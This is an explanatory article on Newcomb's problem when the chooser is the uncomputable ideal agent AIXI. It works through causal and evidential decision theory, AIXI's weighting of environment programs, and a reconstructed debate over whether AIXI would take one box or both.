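# Newcomb's problem when the predicted agent is uncomputable, as AIXI is

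## Newcomb's problem, AIXI and uncomputability

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of rational choice. An agent faces two boxes, and the contents of one depend on what a predictor forecast the agent would do. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, proposed by Marcus Hutter in 2000. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

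AIXI raises a difficulty for Newcomb's problem that a human chooser does not, because no computer program can calculate AIXI's choices in general. It is natural to picture a reliable predictor as a machine that runs a copy of the chooser, but no ordinary machine can run AIXI. Writers who have considered the case disagree about whether AIXI would take one box or two, and some doubt that the case is still Newcomb's problem.

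### Two boxes and two principles

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone, which is one-boxing, or both boxes, which is two-boxing. Before the agent chooses, a predictor (often called Omega) forecasts the choice. It puts the million in the opaque box if it expects one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it expects two-boxing. The predictor is reliable, and the agent knows all of this.

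| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Nozick built the case to set two standard principles of choice against each other. Under the dominance principle, an agent should prefer an option that turns out better than its rival in every possible state of the world. In each column of the table, the two-boxer ends up $1,000 richer than the one-boxer, and by the time of the choice the agent can no longer affect which column is actual, so by this principle the agent should take both boxes.

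Under the principle of expected utility, an agent should weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability given the option, and pick the option with the larger total. A reliable predictor has probably filled the box for a one-boxer and left it empty for a two-boxer. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the expected value of one-boxing is $900,000 (90% of $1 million) and that of two-boxing is $101,000 (the sure $1,000 plus 10% of $1 million).

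How accurate must the predictor be for this second line of reasoning to favor one box? Let p be the probability that the forecast is correct, and suppose for the moment that it is the same whichever choice the agent makes. The expected payoffs are then:

One-boxing: p × 1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − p × 1,000,000

The first exceeds the second when 2,000,000 × p is greater than 1,001,000, or when p is above 0.5005. A predictor therefore needs just over one more correct forecast in two thousand than a fair coin would get on average.

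The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, reached the same figure without assuming that the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. Let A be the agent's confidence that the prediction is right given that she takes both boxes, and B her confidence that it is right given that she takes one. One-boxing is worth B × 1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth a sure 1,000 plus (1 − A) × 1,000,000. One-boxing is therefore worth more when the average of A and B exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. If value is proportional to money, r is 0.001 and the threshold is again 0.5005. Because only the average matters, the predictor can be much less accurate for one group than for the other. For example, if it identifies every two-boxer but only one in a hundred one-boxers, one-boxing is still worth $10,000 and two-boxing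 $1,000.

Lewis concluded that the near-infallible predictor of the usual story is inessential, because the two conceptions of rationality already disagree when the predictor does little better than chance. (Lewis himself would take both boxes however good the predictor was.) Below that threshold, both conceptions recommend taking both boxes, and Lewis was willing to call even that "non-problem" a version of Newcomb's problem. A predictor that cannot copy AIXI may still be accurate enough for the two conceptions to disagree about what AIXI should do. If it is not, both recommend that AIXI take both boxes.

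Lewis also removed other features of the problem. The forecast need not come first, provided that the agent's choice has no effect on it, and nobody need believe it, as long as some potentially predictive process controls the money. He thought the best example of such a process was simulation, which means making a replica of the chooser, putting it in a replica of the situation, and seeing what it does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus. It might also be a bad copy, or another person in the same position. This last case led Lewis to the claim in his title, because each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma is then a rough predictor of the other.

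Philosophers have never agreed on whether to take one box or both in Newcomb's problem. In a 2009 survey of 931 respondents, 31.4% favored two-boxing and 21.3% favored one-boxing. By 2020, those shares had risen to 39.0% and 31.2%.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Each of Nozick's principles has since become a general theory. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) state both theories in a common notation in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. Let a be an action, e what the agent then perceives, u(e) the utility of e, and s a state that the agent cannot observe when it chooses. In Newcomb's problem, s is the content of the opaque box.

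Evidential decision theory is the rule that an agent should judge an action by what it should expect on learning that it takes that action. It picks the action with the largest value of

Σₑ P(e | a) × u(e), where P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) × P(s | a).

Causal decision theory is the rule that an agent should judge an action by what the action brings about. It picks the action with the largest value of

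Σₑ P(e | do(a)) × u(e), where P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) × P(s).

The expression do(a) stands for an intervention that sets the action from outside. This cuts every link from earlier causes to the action, so the action is no longer evidence about those causes. The formulas differ only in that an evidential reasoner uses P(s | a), the probability of the hidden state given the action, while a causal reasoner uses P(s).

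Applied to Newcomb's problem, the two formulas give the two familiar arguments. For the evidential reasoner, the probability of a full box is p given one-boxing and 1 − p given two-boxing, which gives the expected values worked out above. The causal reasoner uses a single probability, c, that the box is full, whichever choice is made. One-boxing is then worth c × 1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth c × 1,000,000 + 1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for any values of c and p. On this view, two-boxing is better even if the predictor is certain to be right, because the one-boxer, though sure to get the million, would have got $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this argument about a certain predictor to Howard Sobel.

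Causal decision theory has several other formulations. Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter to Lewis that the agent should replace the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional, such as "if I were to take one box, the prediction would have been one-boxing". Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a developed version of this idea in 1978. Lewis's 1981 version averages over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its acts. Under all of these formulations, the agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

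Earning more money in Newcomb's problem does not show that evidential reasoning is better in general. Everitt and colleagues give a case that counts against it. In an imaginary world, a parasite makes its hosts feel unwell and also draws them to cats, and someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting the kitten is pleasant, but it is also evidence of infection. The evidential rule therefore advises against petting it, even though holding back would not cure an infection, while the causal rule permits it.

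A third rule in the same paper matters more for AIXI than either of these. Artificial intelligence research usually treats agent and environment as separate things that interact only by exchanging actions and percepts. The matching decision rule, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, uses a function that takes an action and returns a probability for each percept, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The rule does not specify where the function comes from. Everitt and colleagues observe that Newcomb's problem has no proper formulation in these terms until somebody supplies it. An agent given P(e | a) reasons evidentially, while one given P(e | do(a)) reasons causally. (They also extend both theories to sequences of choices.) AIXI follows this third rule, so whether it one-boxes depends on the function from actions to percepts that its hypotheses provide, and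 cannot be determined from its maximizing step alone.

### How AIXI chooses

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent that interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible up to some horizon. If it knew the environment, it could find the best policy (a rule that fixes an action for every possible history) by search. Hutter proposes AIXI for the case where the agent does not know the environment.

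AIXI's hypotheses are environment programs, which take the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards. AIXI considers all such programs, including those that simulate a room with two boxes. Two kinds are relevant to Newcomb's problem. In a fixed-contents program, the opaque box is either full or empty, whatever the agent does. In an action-linked program, the opaque box contains a million if the agent one-boxes and nothing if it two-boxes.

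AIXI weights each program q by 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight. A hypothesis that takes 100 bits to write down starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 110. Hutter presents this as a precise form of Occam's razor, the maxim that we should prefer the simplest theory that fits the facts.

Then AIXI learns, by striking out programs. It feeds its own past actions to every program and keeps only those that return exactly the percepts it has in fact received. Suppose AIXI has watched the predictor play with other people, and in the third game the opaque box was full. Every program that returns an empty box for the third game drops out. The survivors keep their original weights, and nothing else about them changes. (Environments may also be random, in which case a hypothesis loses weight in proportion to how improbable it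 made the observations.)

What remains is to maximize. Hutter's formula for the action in cycle k is, in words and symbols:

action = the first step of the policy π that maximizes Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(π, q),

where the sum runs over the programs q that fit the history, and V(π, q) is the total reward from cycle k up to the horizon when policy π interacts with program q. The policy has to agree with what the agent has already done. AIXI plans over whole policies because a move that pays nothing now, as in chess, can pay later.

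If the boxes are the last thing AIXI will ever face, the planning falls away and the formula is easy to apply. Let F be the combined weight of the surviving fixed-contents programs in which the box is full, E the combined weight of those in which it is empty, and L the combined weight of the surviving action-linked programs. Ignore perverse programs that reward only two-boxers with the million. Then:

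One-boxing: 1,000,000 × (F + L)

Two-boxing: 1,001,000 × F + 1,000 × (E + L)

Subtracting one expected payoff from the other shows that one-boxing wins when L is more than a thousandth of F + E + L. This is equivalent to Lewis's condition that the agent's average confidence in the forecast exceed 0.5005. If λ is the action-linked programs' share of the weight, AIXI's average confidence that the forecast matches its choice is (1 + λ)/2, which exceeds 0.5005 exactly when λ exceeds 0.001. How the rest of the weight divides between full and empty makes no difference. Much of the dispute over AIXI is therefore about whether action-linked programs can keep more than a thousandth of the weight after AIXI updates on the evidence.

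A program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the universal machine, the general-purpose computer that runs it. Hutter treated this dependence as slight, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which he wrote with Jan Leike, shows that AIXI misbehaves seriously for bad choices of machine. Acting on any such set of weights does not lead the agent to explore enough, so a bias in the starting weights can last forever. AIXI may therefore act differently for different universal machines, and a claim about what it would do in Newcomb's problem should come with some reason to think that it holds for more than one of them.

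### The chronological condition

In an environment program, the percept in a given cycle may depend on the actions up to and including that cycle, but not on later ones. Leike and Hutter (2015) state this formally in *On the Computability of AIXI*. Here, ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁a₂…) is the probability that environment ν returns the percepts e₁ to eₜ when the agent's actions are a₁, a₂ and so on. The environment is chronological if this probability is the same for any two action sequences that agree up to cycle t.

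Hutter builds the condition into his model, in which the agent and the environment are two Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on tapes. They share one tape for actions and one for percepts, and neither can read a symbol before the other has written it. Each also has a private work tape that the other cannot read.

The condition allows Newcomb's problem, even though the predictor reacts to a choice that the agent has yet to make. It constrains only percepts, so we can still interpret a program as putting the money in the box before the agent acts. AIXI perceives the contents only when it opens the box, which happens after it acts. A program that returns "full" after one-boxing and "empty" after two-boxing therefore respects the order of cycles, and such action-linked programs are legitimate hypotheses.

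In a variant of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box stands on a scale and AIXI reads the weight one cycle before it chooses. Because that percept comes before the choice, no environment program can make it depend on the choice. The program can still make it depend on AIXI's past actions, or on any calculation the program can do itself. In the usual story, the predictor inspects the chooser's brain or source code, but in Hutter's model the agent and environment have private work tapes, so the environment has access only to what the agent has done so far.

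### What "uncomputable" means

A function is computable if some program always finishes with the right answer. The standard example of an uncomputable function comes from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program would ever stop on a given input.

Suppose a program H could determine, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D. Given the text of any program, D uses H to check whether that program stops when its input is its own text, and then does the opposite. If H outputs "stops", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H predicts about it, so H is wrong and cannot exist as described. Running a program and waiting doesn't solve the problem either. If the program stops, we will eventually see it, but if it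 hasn't stopped after a billion steps, it could still stop later or run forever.

AIXI has the same problem when it eliminates programs that don't fit its history. Checking a program's fit requires knowing what it returns for AIXI's past actions, and some programs run forever without returning the next percept. An ordinary computer can run all the programs in parallel and add 2^(−ℓ(q)) to a running total each time one of them reproduces the history. The total approaches the true value, but there is no way to tell when it is close enough, because a short program that hasn't returned anything yet may be slow or may be stuck, and short programs have large weights. In the sum above, AIXI's choice could depend on whether one such program belongs in L or should be left out of the sum entirely.

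This difficulty rules out only one obvious method of calculating AIXI's choices. Leike and Hutter rule out every method by showing that, for a suitable universal machine, the calculation is at least as hard as the halting problem in every version of AIXI they examine. How much harder it is depends on the version and on how exact the answer must be.

Because AIXI is uncomputable, no program can work out its choice from an arbitrary history, but a program can still predict it correctly in particular cases. Leike and Hutter point out that for one fixed, finite lifetime the best policy is a finite table, and for any finite table there is a program that contains it. In the extreme case of a single meeting with the boxes, either the program that prints "one box" or the program that prints "two boxes" predicts AIXI perfectly. A predictor could be right about AIXI by luck, or because someone found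 a proof that covers the case.

Hutter also designed AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI limited to programs of length at most l that run for at most t steps per cycle. It needs computing time of the order of t × 2^l, which is hopeless in practice, but a predictor with that much time could run an exact copy. Predicting AIXItl is therefore hard only because of the resources required, and the puzzle about AIXI itself does not arise in the same form.

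### What each side can calculate

A predictor that is an ordinary computer cannot build a replica of AIXI, so it cannot use Lewis's preferred method of prediction. It might instead prove a theorem about AIXI's formula, approximate the formula, or extrapolate from AIXI's past behavior. These methods may still be good enough, since the required accuracy is only 0.5005.

AIXI does not face the same limit when it predicts a computable predictor. The predictor's method is a finite program, so some of AIXI's environment programs contain it, along with the boxes and the rule for filling them. AIXI's formula uses the output of all these programs, however long a real machine would take to compute it. If its history has singled out the right program, AIXI can know the forecast before it chooses. A predictor that could do the same to AIXI would have to be uncomputable, and AIXI's hypotheses need not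 include a world containing such a predictor.

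## The case that AIXI takes both boxes

The fullest argument that AIXI would two-box comes from a 2014 forum debate, in the comments under a post about how common Newcomb-like situations are. One participant argued that AIXI behaves much like a causal decision theorist and would leave with $1,000 for much the same reason. Nobody in the debate gave a formal proof, so each step needs checking against AIXI's definition.

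### Both actions go into the same program

AIXI compares the two choices by running every surviving environment program once with each choice as input. In a fixed-contents program, the opaque box holds the same amount both times, so two-boxing earns $1,000 more, as in Nozick's dominance argument. Two-boxing therefore earns $1,000 more in any weighted average of such programs, however likely AIXI thinks it is that the box is full.

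Another participant in the debate objected that AIXI's programs generate whole histories, including AIXI's actions, and take no input. If that were true, AIXI would judge two-boxing by looking only at the programs in which it two-boxes. Given good evidence that the predictor is accurate, the opaque box would be empty in most of those programs and full in most of the programs in which AIXI one-boxes. AIXI would therefore reason evidentially and take one box.

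Hutter's definition rules this reading out because it treats actions as inputs. When AIXI considers an action, it discards no programs and changes none of their weights. In the notation used earlier for the two decision theories, the program q replaces the hidden state s, and P(q | a) equals P(q) for every action a. AIXI therefore treats its uncertainty about which program is true as a causal reasoner would. Its choice can affect the box's contents only within an action-linked program.

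### Why experience favors fixed contents

AIXI will therefore two-box unless action-linked programs keep more than a thousandth of the weight. The advocate of two-boxing described a way for AIXI to learn about the predictor that he thought would leave these programs with much less than that. Before its own turn, AIXI watches the predictor play against 1,000 other agents, some of whom take one box and some both. In each game, AIXI sees whether the predictor puts the money in the box, then watches the box until the player chooses. The prediction is right every time. Meanwhile, the boxes for AIXI's own game sit untouched in its view.

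A program that listed the forecasts and the choices separately could need up to 1,000 more bits than one that derived both from the same facts about each player. AIXI therefore gives nearly all the weight to programs in which the predictor examines the player, predicts the player's choice, and fills the box or leaves it empty before the player chooses.

When AIXI's turn comes, its action enters the program from outside. For the contents to depend on that action, the program needs an extra clause. When the player is AIXI, this clause must make the predictor copy a particular entry from AIXI's sequence of actions, one that AIXI has yet to output, instead of examining the player in the usual way. The clause makes the program longer without helping to explain the 1,000 games. If the only rival were the same program without the clause, ten extra bits would be enough to push the longer program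 below a thousandth of the total weight.

An opponent replied that the clause might take fewer than a hundred bits, and that AIXI could gather enough evidence to outweigh those bits by playing the game many times itself. (A different reply is that a program might leave the box's contents undecided until it reads the action.) The advocate answered that a repeated game is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the agent can then choose its actions to influence later forecasts.

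He also claimed that the penalty on action-linked programs grows as AIXI learns more about the world, but this is only partly right. More observations do eliminate crude action-linked programs, such as a short one that links the boxes to the choice but mispredicts the rest of the room. They don't eliminate a program that matches the best fixed-contents program in everything except the extra clause. The two programs return the same percepts for all 1,000 games, and would do so for a million, so the ratio of their weights never changes. The case for two-boxing therefore depends on the length of the clause. Ten bits would be very short for a clause like this in any ordinary programming language, but someone could contrive a universal machine on which it takes almost no bits.

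### The missing common cause

An outside observer would have a simpler explanation of why the forecast matches AIXI's choice. The two have a common cause in AIXI's formula, which determines the choice and which the predictor studied to make its forecast. AIXI has no such hypothesis, because its hypotheses are programs that receive its action as input and do not derive it from anything else. A program that tried to derive the action would have to compute AIXI's formula, which no program can do in general.

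The same restriction appears in a published theorem about a different game. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, imagines n opaque boxes and a predictor that can compute the probability the agent assigns to picking each one. The predictor puts a prize in a box that the agent thinks it has at most a 1/n chance of picking. The agent can work out which box that is, but if it is unsure of its own choice, it must still expect to pick a different one with a probability of at least 1 − 1/n, or at least one half when there are two boxes.

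Hoang observes that the theorem does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI's hypotheses leave out predictors that exploit knowledge of the agent. In its framework, the environment's response can depend on past events and the latest action, but not on the policy that produced the action. The expected reward for an action is therefore the same however likely AIXI thought that action was. Hoang notes that critics call this unrealistic, since a real agent is part of its environment, where others can analyze it.

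Everitt and colleagues describe an agent without this restriction. In their model, a hidden state can influence both the agent's action and what it then perceives, and the agent assigns probabilities to its own future actions. Such an agent can represent the common cause in Newcomb's problem, but its choice still depends on whether it uses the evidential or the causal formula, which give different answers. AIXI's lack of a common-cause hypothesis is therefore not enough to explain why it would two-box. It does remove one possible reason for one-boxing, which is that the choice is evidence about something that also shaped the forecast.

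*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) finds a similar gap in causal decision theory, whose causal map of the problem leaves out the agent's own decision function. If another process reliably gives the same outputs as the agent, and neither causes the other, the theory treats the two as independent.

If the predictor is computable, a fixed-contents program with an empty box can correctly predict everything that AIXI will ever perceive. One opponent in the forum debate therefore went too far in concluding that a two-boxing AIXI must have a false picture of the world. The program is wrong only about what would happen if AIXI one-boxed. It still returns an empty box for that input, whereas the predictor would have filled the box if AIXI's formula had favored one-boxing. AIXI two-boxes, so it never observes the mistake.

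### A predictor that reasons about the formula

All this concerns what AIXI would do, but a predictor must also be able to forecast it. A predictor that tries to simulate AIXI will run out of time, and one participant suggested that it would then leave the box empty by default. The advocate of two-boxing replied with a better predictor, which he called "More Intelligent Finite Omega". It looks for a proof, or at least a convincing argument, about what AIXI's formula recommends, and it reasons as follows:

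1. AIXI can simulate this predictor accurately, so it will have worked out whether the box is full or empty.
2. If the box is full, AIXI's best action is to take both boxes. If the box is empty, its best action is also to take both.
3. AIXI will therefore take both boxes, and the box should be left empty.

If the predictor had filled the box, AIXI would still have taken both and the forecast would have been wrong. On this view, the predictor can predict AIXI's choice even though AIXI's formula is uncomputable, because it needs to know only what the formula recommends in this one case. The advocate compared this to chess, where he could confidently predict that AIXI would beat him if it wanted to, though he could not have run AIXI to find out.

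This predictor fills the box for agents it expects to one-box, and it would have filled AIXI's box if the formula had yielded one-boxing. This answers an opponent's complaint that the predictor does not predict anything and might as well leave the box empty and announce the fact.

AIXI's ability to reconstruct the forecast also supports two-boxing under evidential reasoning. In Hoang's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor estimates the probability that the player will one-box and fills the box with that probability. A player who thinks the predictor knows no more about her decision than she does should take both boxes, even if she treats her choice as evidence, because she learns nothing new from it about an estimate she could have made herself. One-boxing becomes better only if she thinks the predictor knows much more than she does. AIXI should therefore take both boxes if it has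 all of a computable predictor's data.

### Is the argument circular?

The predictor seems to reach its conclusion by assuming that AIXI can already work out what that conclusion will be. The participant who suggested the simulating predictor worried about this at first. He later decided the proof was sound but did not write it out.

The second step of the proof is not circular, because the predictor gets the same answer whether it assumes the box is full or empty, and so does not need to know its own forecast in advance. The second step also works without the first, since an AIXI that has no idea whether the box is full still expects $1,000 more from two-boxing, provided that its programs treat the contents as fixed.

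That proviso is the weak point, because the predictor's reasoning does not establish it. Let λ again be the share of the weight that belongs to action-linked programs. If λ is below 0.001, AIXI takes both boxes, and a predictor that knows this leaves the box empty. If λ is above 0.001, AIXI takes one box, and a predictor that knows this fills it. The forecast is correct in both cases. Finding the box empty in the first case does not count against action-linked programs, since they also return an empty box when AIXI takes both.

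The predictor therefore has to start from a fact about AIXI's weights. The advocate thought λ was small because simpler programs have the predictor fill the box by its ordinary methods. If he is right about that, the rest follows without the circular argument that AIXI must regard the box as empty because it will two-box, and will two-box because it regards the contents as fixed. A computable predictor cannot in general calculate λ, so it too would have to rely on an argument about simplicity or on a proof for a particular universal machine.

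### When both boxes are transparent

The case for two-boxing is much easier to make when the agent can see into both boxes. In this variant, as *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes it, the predictor puts the million in the second box only if it expects the agent to one-box after seeing the money.

AIXI now perceives the contents before it acts, so the chronological condition rules out action-linked programs, however short, as it did with the box on the scale. If AIXI sees a million dollars, the box is full in every remaining program, and AIXI compares $1,001,000 for two-boxing with $1,000,000 for one-boxing.

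Because the reward still comes after the action, AIXI also gives some weight to programs in which a visible million could vanish when the agent reaches for both boxes. It takes both boxes as long as these programs have less than a thousandth of the weight. Ordinary experience of picking up visible objects is direct evidence against them, whereas watching other people's games was not evidence against the extra clause in the opaque case. The predictor can therefore be fairly sure that AIXI would take both boxes if it saw the million, so it leaves the second box empty. AIXI sees the empty box and collects $1,000.

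Planning ahead does not help AIXI get the million. If two policies are identical until the boxes come into view, and differ only in what they do when the second box is full, an environment program receives the same actions from both up to that point. It must therefore show them the same contents, and the two-boxing policy earns $1,000 more whenever the second box is full. AIXI could improve its position only through an earlier action that the predictor can observe, such as signing a contract to pay a large fine if it two-boxes.

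An evidential reasoner would also take both boxes here. Once an agent has seen the contents, it assigns them probability 1 whichever action it considers, so P(s | a) equals P(s) and the evidential and causal formulas give the same answer.

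## The case that AIXI takes one box

In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows that the predictor is reliable. The main advocate of one-boxing in the forum debate argued that AIXI can know this only if it gives most of its weight to programs in which the contents of the opaque box match its next choice. AIXI's hypotheses include such programs. If these programs have too little weight to determine AIXI's choice, he said, then by definition AIXI has not yet had enough evidence that it is facing Newcomb's problem.

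He agreed that AIXI would take both boxes if someone merely showed it the boxes and asked it to choose, since a world without a predictor is simpler. His claim was about an AIXI that has come to believe in the predictor.

### Five classes of outcome

He sorted the programs that fit AIXI's history by what they produce next. He assumed that the programs also generate AIXI's actions, so each one produces a single combination of action, box contents and reward.

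| Class | AIXI's action | What AIXI finds | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One-boxing | Opaque box full | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | Two-boxing | Opaque box empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | One-boxing | Opaque box empty | $0 |
| 4 | Two-boxing | Opaque box full | $1,001,000 |
| 5 | Either | Anything else, such as a pink elephant | Any |

An agent that already knows some physics gives class 5 almost no weight. If p₁ to p₄ are the weights of the other classes, the expected payoffs are:

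One-boxing: (1,000,000 × p₁ + 0 × p₃) / (p₁ + p₃)

Two-boxing: (1,000 × p₂ + 1,001,000 × p₄) / (p₂ + p₄)

The forecast is right in classes 1 and 2 and wrong in classes 3 and 4. So if AIXI trusts the predictor, p₁ is much larger than p₃ and p₂ is much larger than p₄. One-boxing is then worth nearly $1,000,000 and two-boxing not much more than $1,000.

The result depends on dividing by the weight of each action. Suppose p₁ = 0.09, p₃ = 0.01, p₂ = 0.81 and p₄ = 0.09. The programs in which AIXI one-boxes have only a tenth of the total weight, but dividing by that tenth makes one-boxing worth $900,000, against $101,000 for two-boxing. This is the evidential calculation, so an evidential reasoner gets the same figures for a predictor that is right 90% of the time.

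### Actions as inputs

The advocate of two-boxing replied that AIXI's programs take actions as input. His opponent then traced Hutter's formula for AIXI back to an earlier equation in the same paper, the definition of Ray Solomonoff's universal prior. Hutter made AIXI by extending Solomonoff's method of predicting sequences. Solomonoff's programs have no input and only print a string. In his method, the probability that a given symbol comes next is the weight of the programs that print the string with that symbol added, divided by the weight of all the programs that print the string so far.

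Solomonoff's equation is for a passive observer. Hutter adapts it for an agent that acts by conditioning on the agent's actions. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) gives the result as U(q, a₁…aₘ), where the universal machine U runs the program q on the actions a₁ to aₘ. The opponent conceded that he had missed this, but did not think it affected the rest of his argument.

It does change what the five classes mean, because each program now belongs to two of them. A fixed-contents program with a full box is in class 1 when the input is one-boxing and in class 4 when it is two-boxing. If the box is empty, the program is in classes 3 and 2. An action-linked program is in classes 1 and 2. Let F and E again be the weights of the fixed-contents programs with a full and an empty box, and L the weight of the action-linked programs. Then:

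p₁ = F + L, p₃ = E, p₂ = E + L, p₄ = F

Fixed-contents programs alone cannot make p₁ much larger than p₃ and p₂ much larger than p₄, because F would have to be both much larger and much smaller than E. If "much larger" means at least 99 times as large, adding the two conditions shows that L must be at least 49 times F + E, or 98% of the total weight. So if AIXI has enough evidence to meet both conditions, action-linked programs dominate and AIXI takes one box.

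The advocate of two-boxing did not accept that Newcomb's problem requires evidence of this kind. In his view, the contents have to match only the choice AIXI actually makes, not one it considers and rejects. A two-boxing AIXI that expects an empty box meets this standard even if L is close to zero.

His opponent found it implausible that no evidence could convince AIXI that its reward depends on its choice in the stronger sense. AIXI's programs include simulations of every human mind and every computable superhuman one, so if people can understand Newcomb's problem, AIXI should be able to as well. But a program that simulates someone who understands the problem must still return some contents for each action, and those contents are either fixed or action-linked. The case for one-boxing therefore depends on whether an action-linked program can be a natural description of a predictor.

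### Programs that read the action late

Participants in the debate suggested several ways to write such a program. One uses a "thunk", a calculation that a program puts off until it needs the result. An environment program could show the predictor arriving, closing the lid and leaving, without working out whether there is money in the box. Once AIXI has chosen, the program reads the choice, works out the matching contents and returns what AIXI finds.

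A program could also split its simulation in two when the predictor prepares the box, putting the money in the box in only one branch. It would run both branches until AIXI acts and then drop the one in which the forecast was wrong. Or, instead of simulating events in order, it could describe the world as a set of constraints, one of which is that the forecast equals the choice, and search for a history that satisfies them all.

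The chronological condition permits all of these programs because AIXI sees the same closed box until it chooses, and the unfinished calculation or the second branch stays on the environment's private work tape. If AIXI watched the predictor put the money in, or weighed the box, its observations would rule these programs out. One participant compared such an agent to Superman, who can see into the box and therefore faces a different problem.

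The advocate of two-boxing answered that AIXI can infer the contents of an opaque box from what it knows about the predictor, even though it cannot see them. That is true, but the chronological condition does not apply to inferences. An action-linked program remains a legitimate hypothesis even if the box is empty in nearly all the other programs.

He also objected to the constraint program. Its rule that the forecast always equals the choice does not explain how the predictor walks, speaks and thinks, which the program must reproduce anyway. The rule is also a poor fit for a predictor that is right only 99% of the time. He thought all of these programs were longer than necessary, which is the simplicity argument for fixed contents.

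### Programs that stop answering

The advocate of one-boxing also suggested a program that assumes in advance which action AIXI will take, fills the box or leaves it empty accordingly, and loops forever if the action it then reads is different. This comes close to his original calculation. The advocate of two-boxing was not sure that AIXI could consider such a program, but Hutter's definition allows it because his environments can be partial functions, which give no output for some inputs.

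Let G be the combined weight of the looping programs that assume one-boxing and fill the box, and H the weight of those that assume two-boxing and leave it empty. A program that never returns the next percept adds no reward to the sum, so the totals that AIXI compares become:

One-boxing: 1,000,000 × (F + L + G)

Two-boxing: 1,001,000 × F + 1,000 × (E + L + H)

If the looping programs had all the weight, AIXI would one-box unless H were more than 1,000 times G. But this choice would have little to do with prediction. AIXI would avoid two-boxing partly because, in the programs that make up G, two-boxing would stop its percepts and so earn it nothing.

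AIXI could instead divide each total by the weight of the programs that return a percept for that action. With only looping programs, this would repeat the five-class calculation, since a program that responds only to one-boxing plays the same role in the calculation as one that generates one-boxing. Another participant proposed an agent of roughly this kind. Its programs would have to print AIXI's actions themselves, and for each choice it would use only the programs that print that choice, with suitably adjusted weights. He described it as a variation on AIXI closer to his own way of making decisions.

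For AIXI as Hutter defines it, the looping condition still makes a program longer. The advocate of one-boxing thought the condition would add only a few bits, and that a fixed amount of evidence could make up for them. His opponent asked what that evidence could be. The loop, like the extra clause in an action-linked program, makes no difference to the percepts so far, so those percepts cannot be evidence for it.

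### Prediction or backward causation?

The advocate of two-boxing also objected that action-linked programs do not describe a prediction, because in them the choice directly causes the contents of the box. The predictor would then be either fake or magical. If it is magical, he said, Newcomb's problem is only a question of whether a million dollars is more than a thousand.

The participant who proposed the variant of AIXI replied with an argument from determinism, using his trip to the store that day as an example. If the world is deterministic, its state at the big bang already settled that he would go, and a world with the same laws in which he stayed at home must have started in a different state. Someone who could examine the initial state could have known in advance whether he would go. This would be an ordinary prediction, because the initial state causes both the prediction and the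 trip.

He interpreted AIXI's formula in the same way. When AIXI considers one-boxing, it gives the universal machine a list of actions that includes one-boxing. He treated this list as part of the simulated world's initial state, where a simulated predictor can read it and fill the box long before AIXI's body moves. When AIXI considers two-boxing, it considers a world that started differently. Nothing in either world travels back in time. He called this a clever hack because it lets AIXI represent its action as a result of the world's initial state without modeling itself.

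The expression U(q, a₁…aₘ) suits this interpretation because the machine receives all the actions together, but the chronological condition still applies. The advocate of two-boxing pointed out that if the action were part of the initial state, AIXI might be able to observe it before choosing, and the condition excludes any program in which this happens. The program must therefore show the action to the predictor but hide it from AIXI until the box is open, which he thought would make the program more complex. His opponent answered that the problem already stipulates an opaque box.

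That answer is incomplete because an opaque box hides only the money, not the facts about AIXI that the predictor consulted. In a realistic deterministic world, two initial states that led to different choices would probably also differ in ways AIXI could notice before choosing. The program therefore still looks contrived, even though the initial-state interpretation answers the objection about backward causation.

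AIXI's choice does not depend on which description is right, because its formula uses only a program's length and the percepts that the program returns for each action. AIXI also does not assume that physics forbids backward causation. The description matters more for deciding which kind of program is true. An action-linked program correctly implies that the predictor would have filled the box if AIXI's formula had yielded one-boxing. But if the predictor forecast two-boxing and a wiring fault then made AIXI's arm take one box, the box would still be empty, as a fixed-contents program implies.

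### Aaronson's simulation argument

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson first made a different argument for one-boxing, about human choosers, in the blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. He defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behavior. He argues that a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication.

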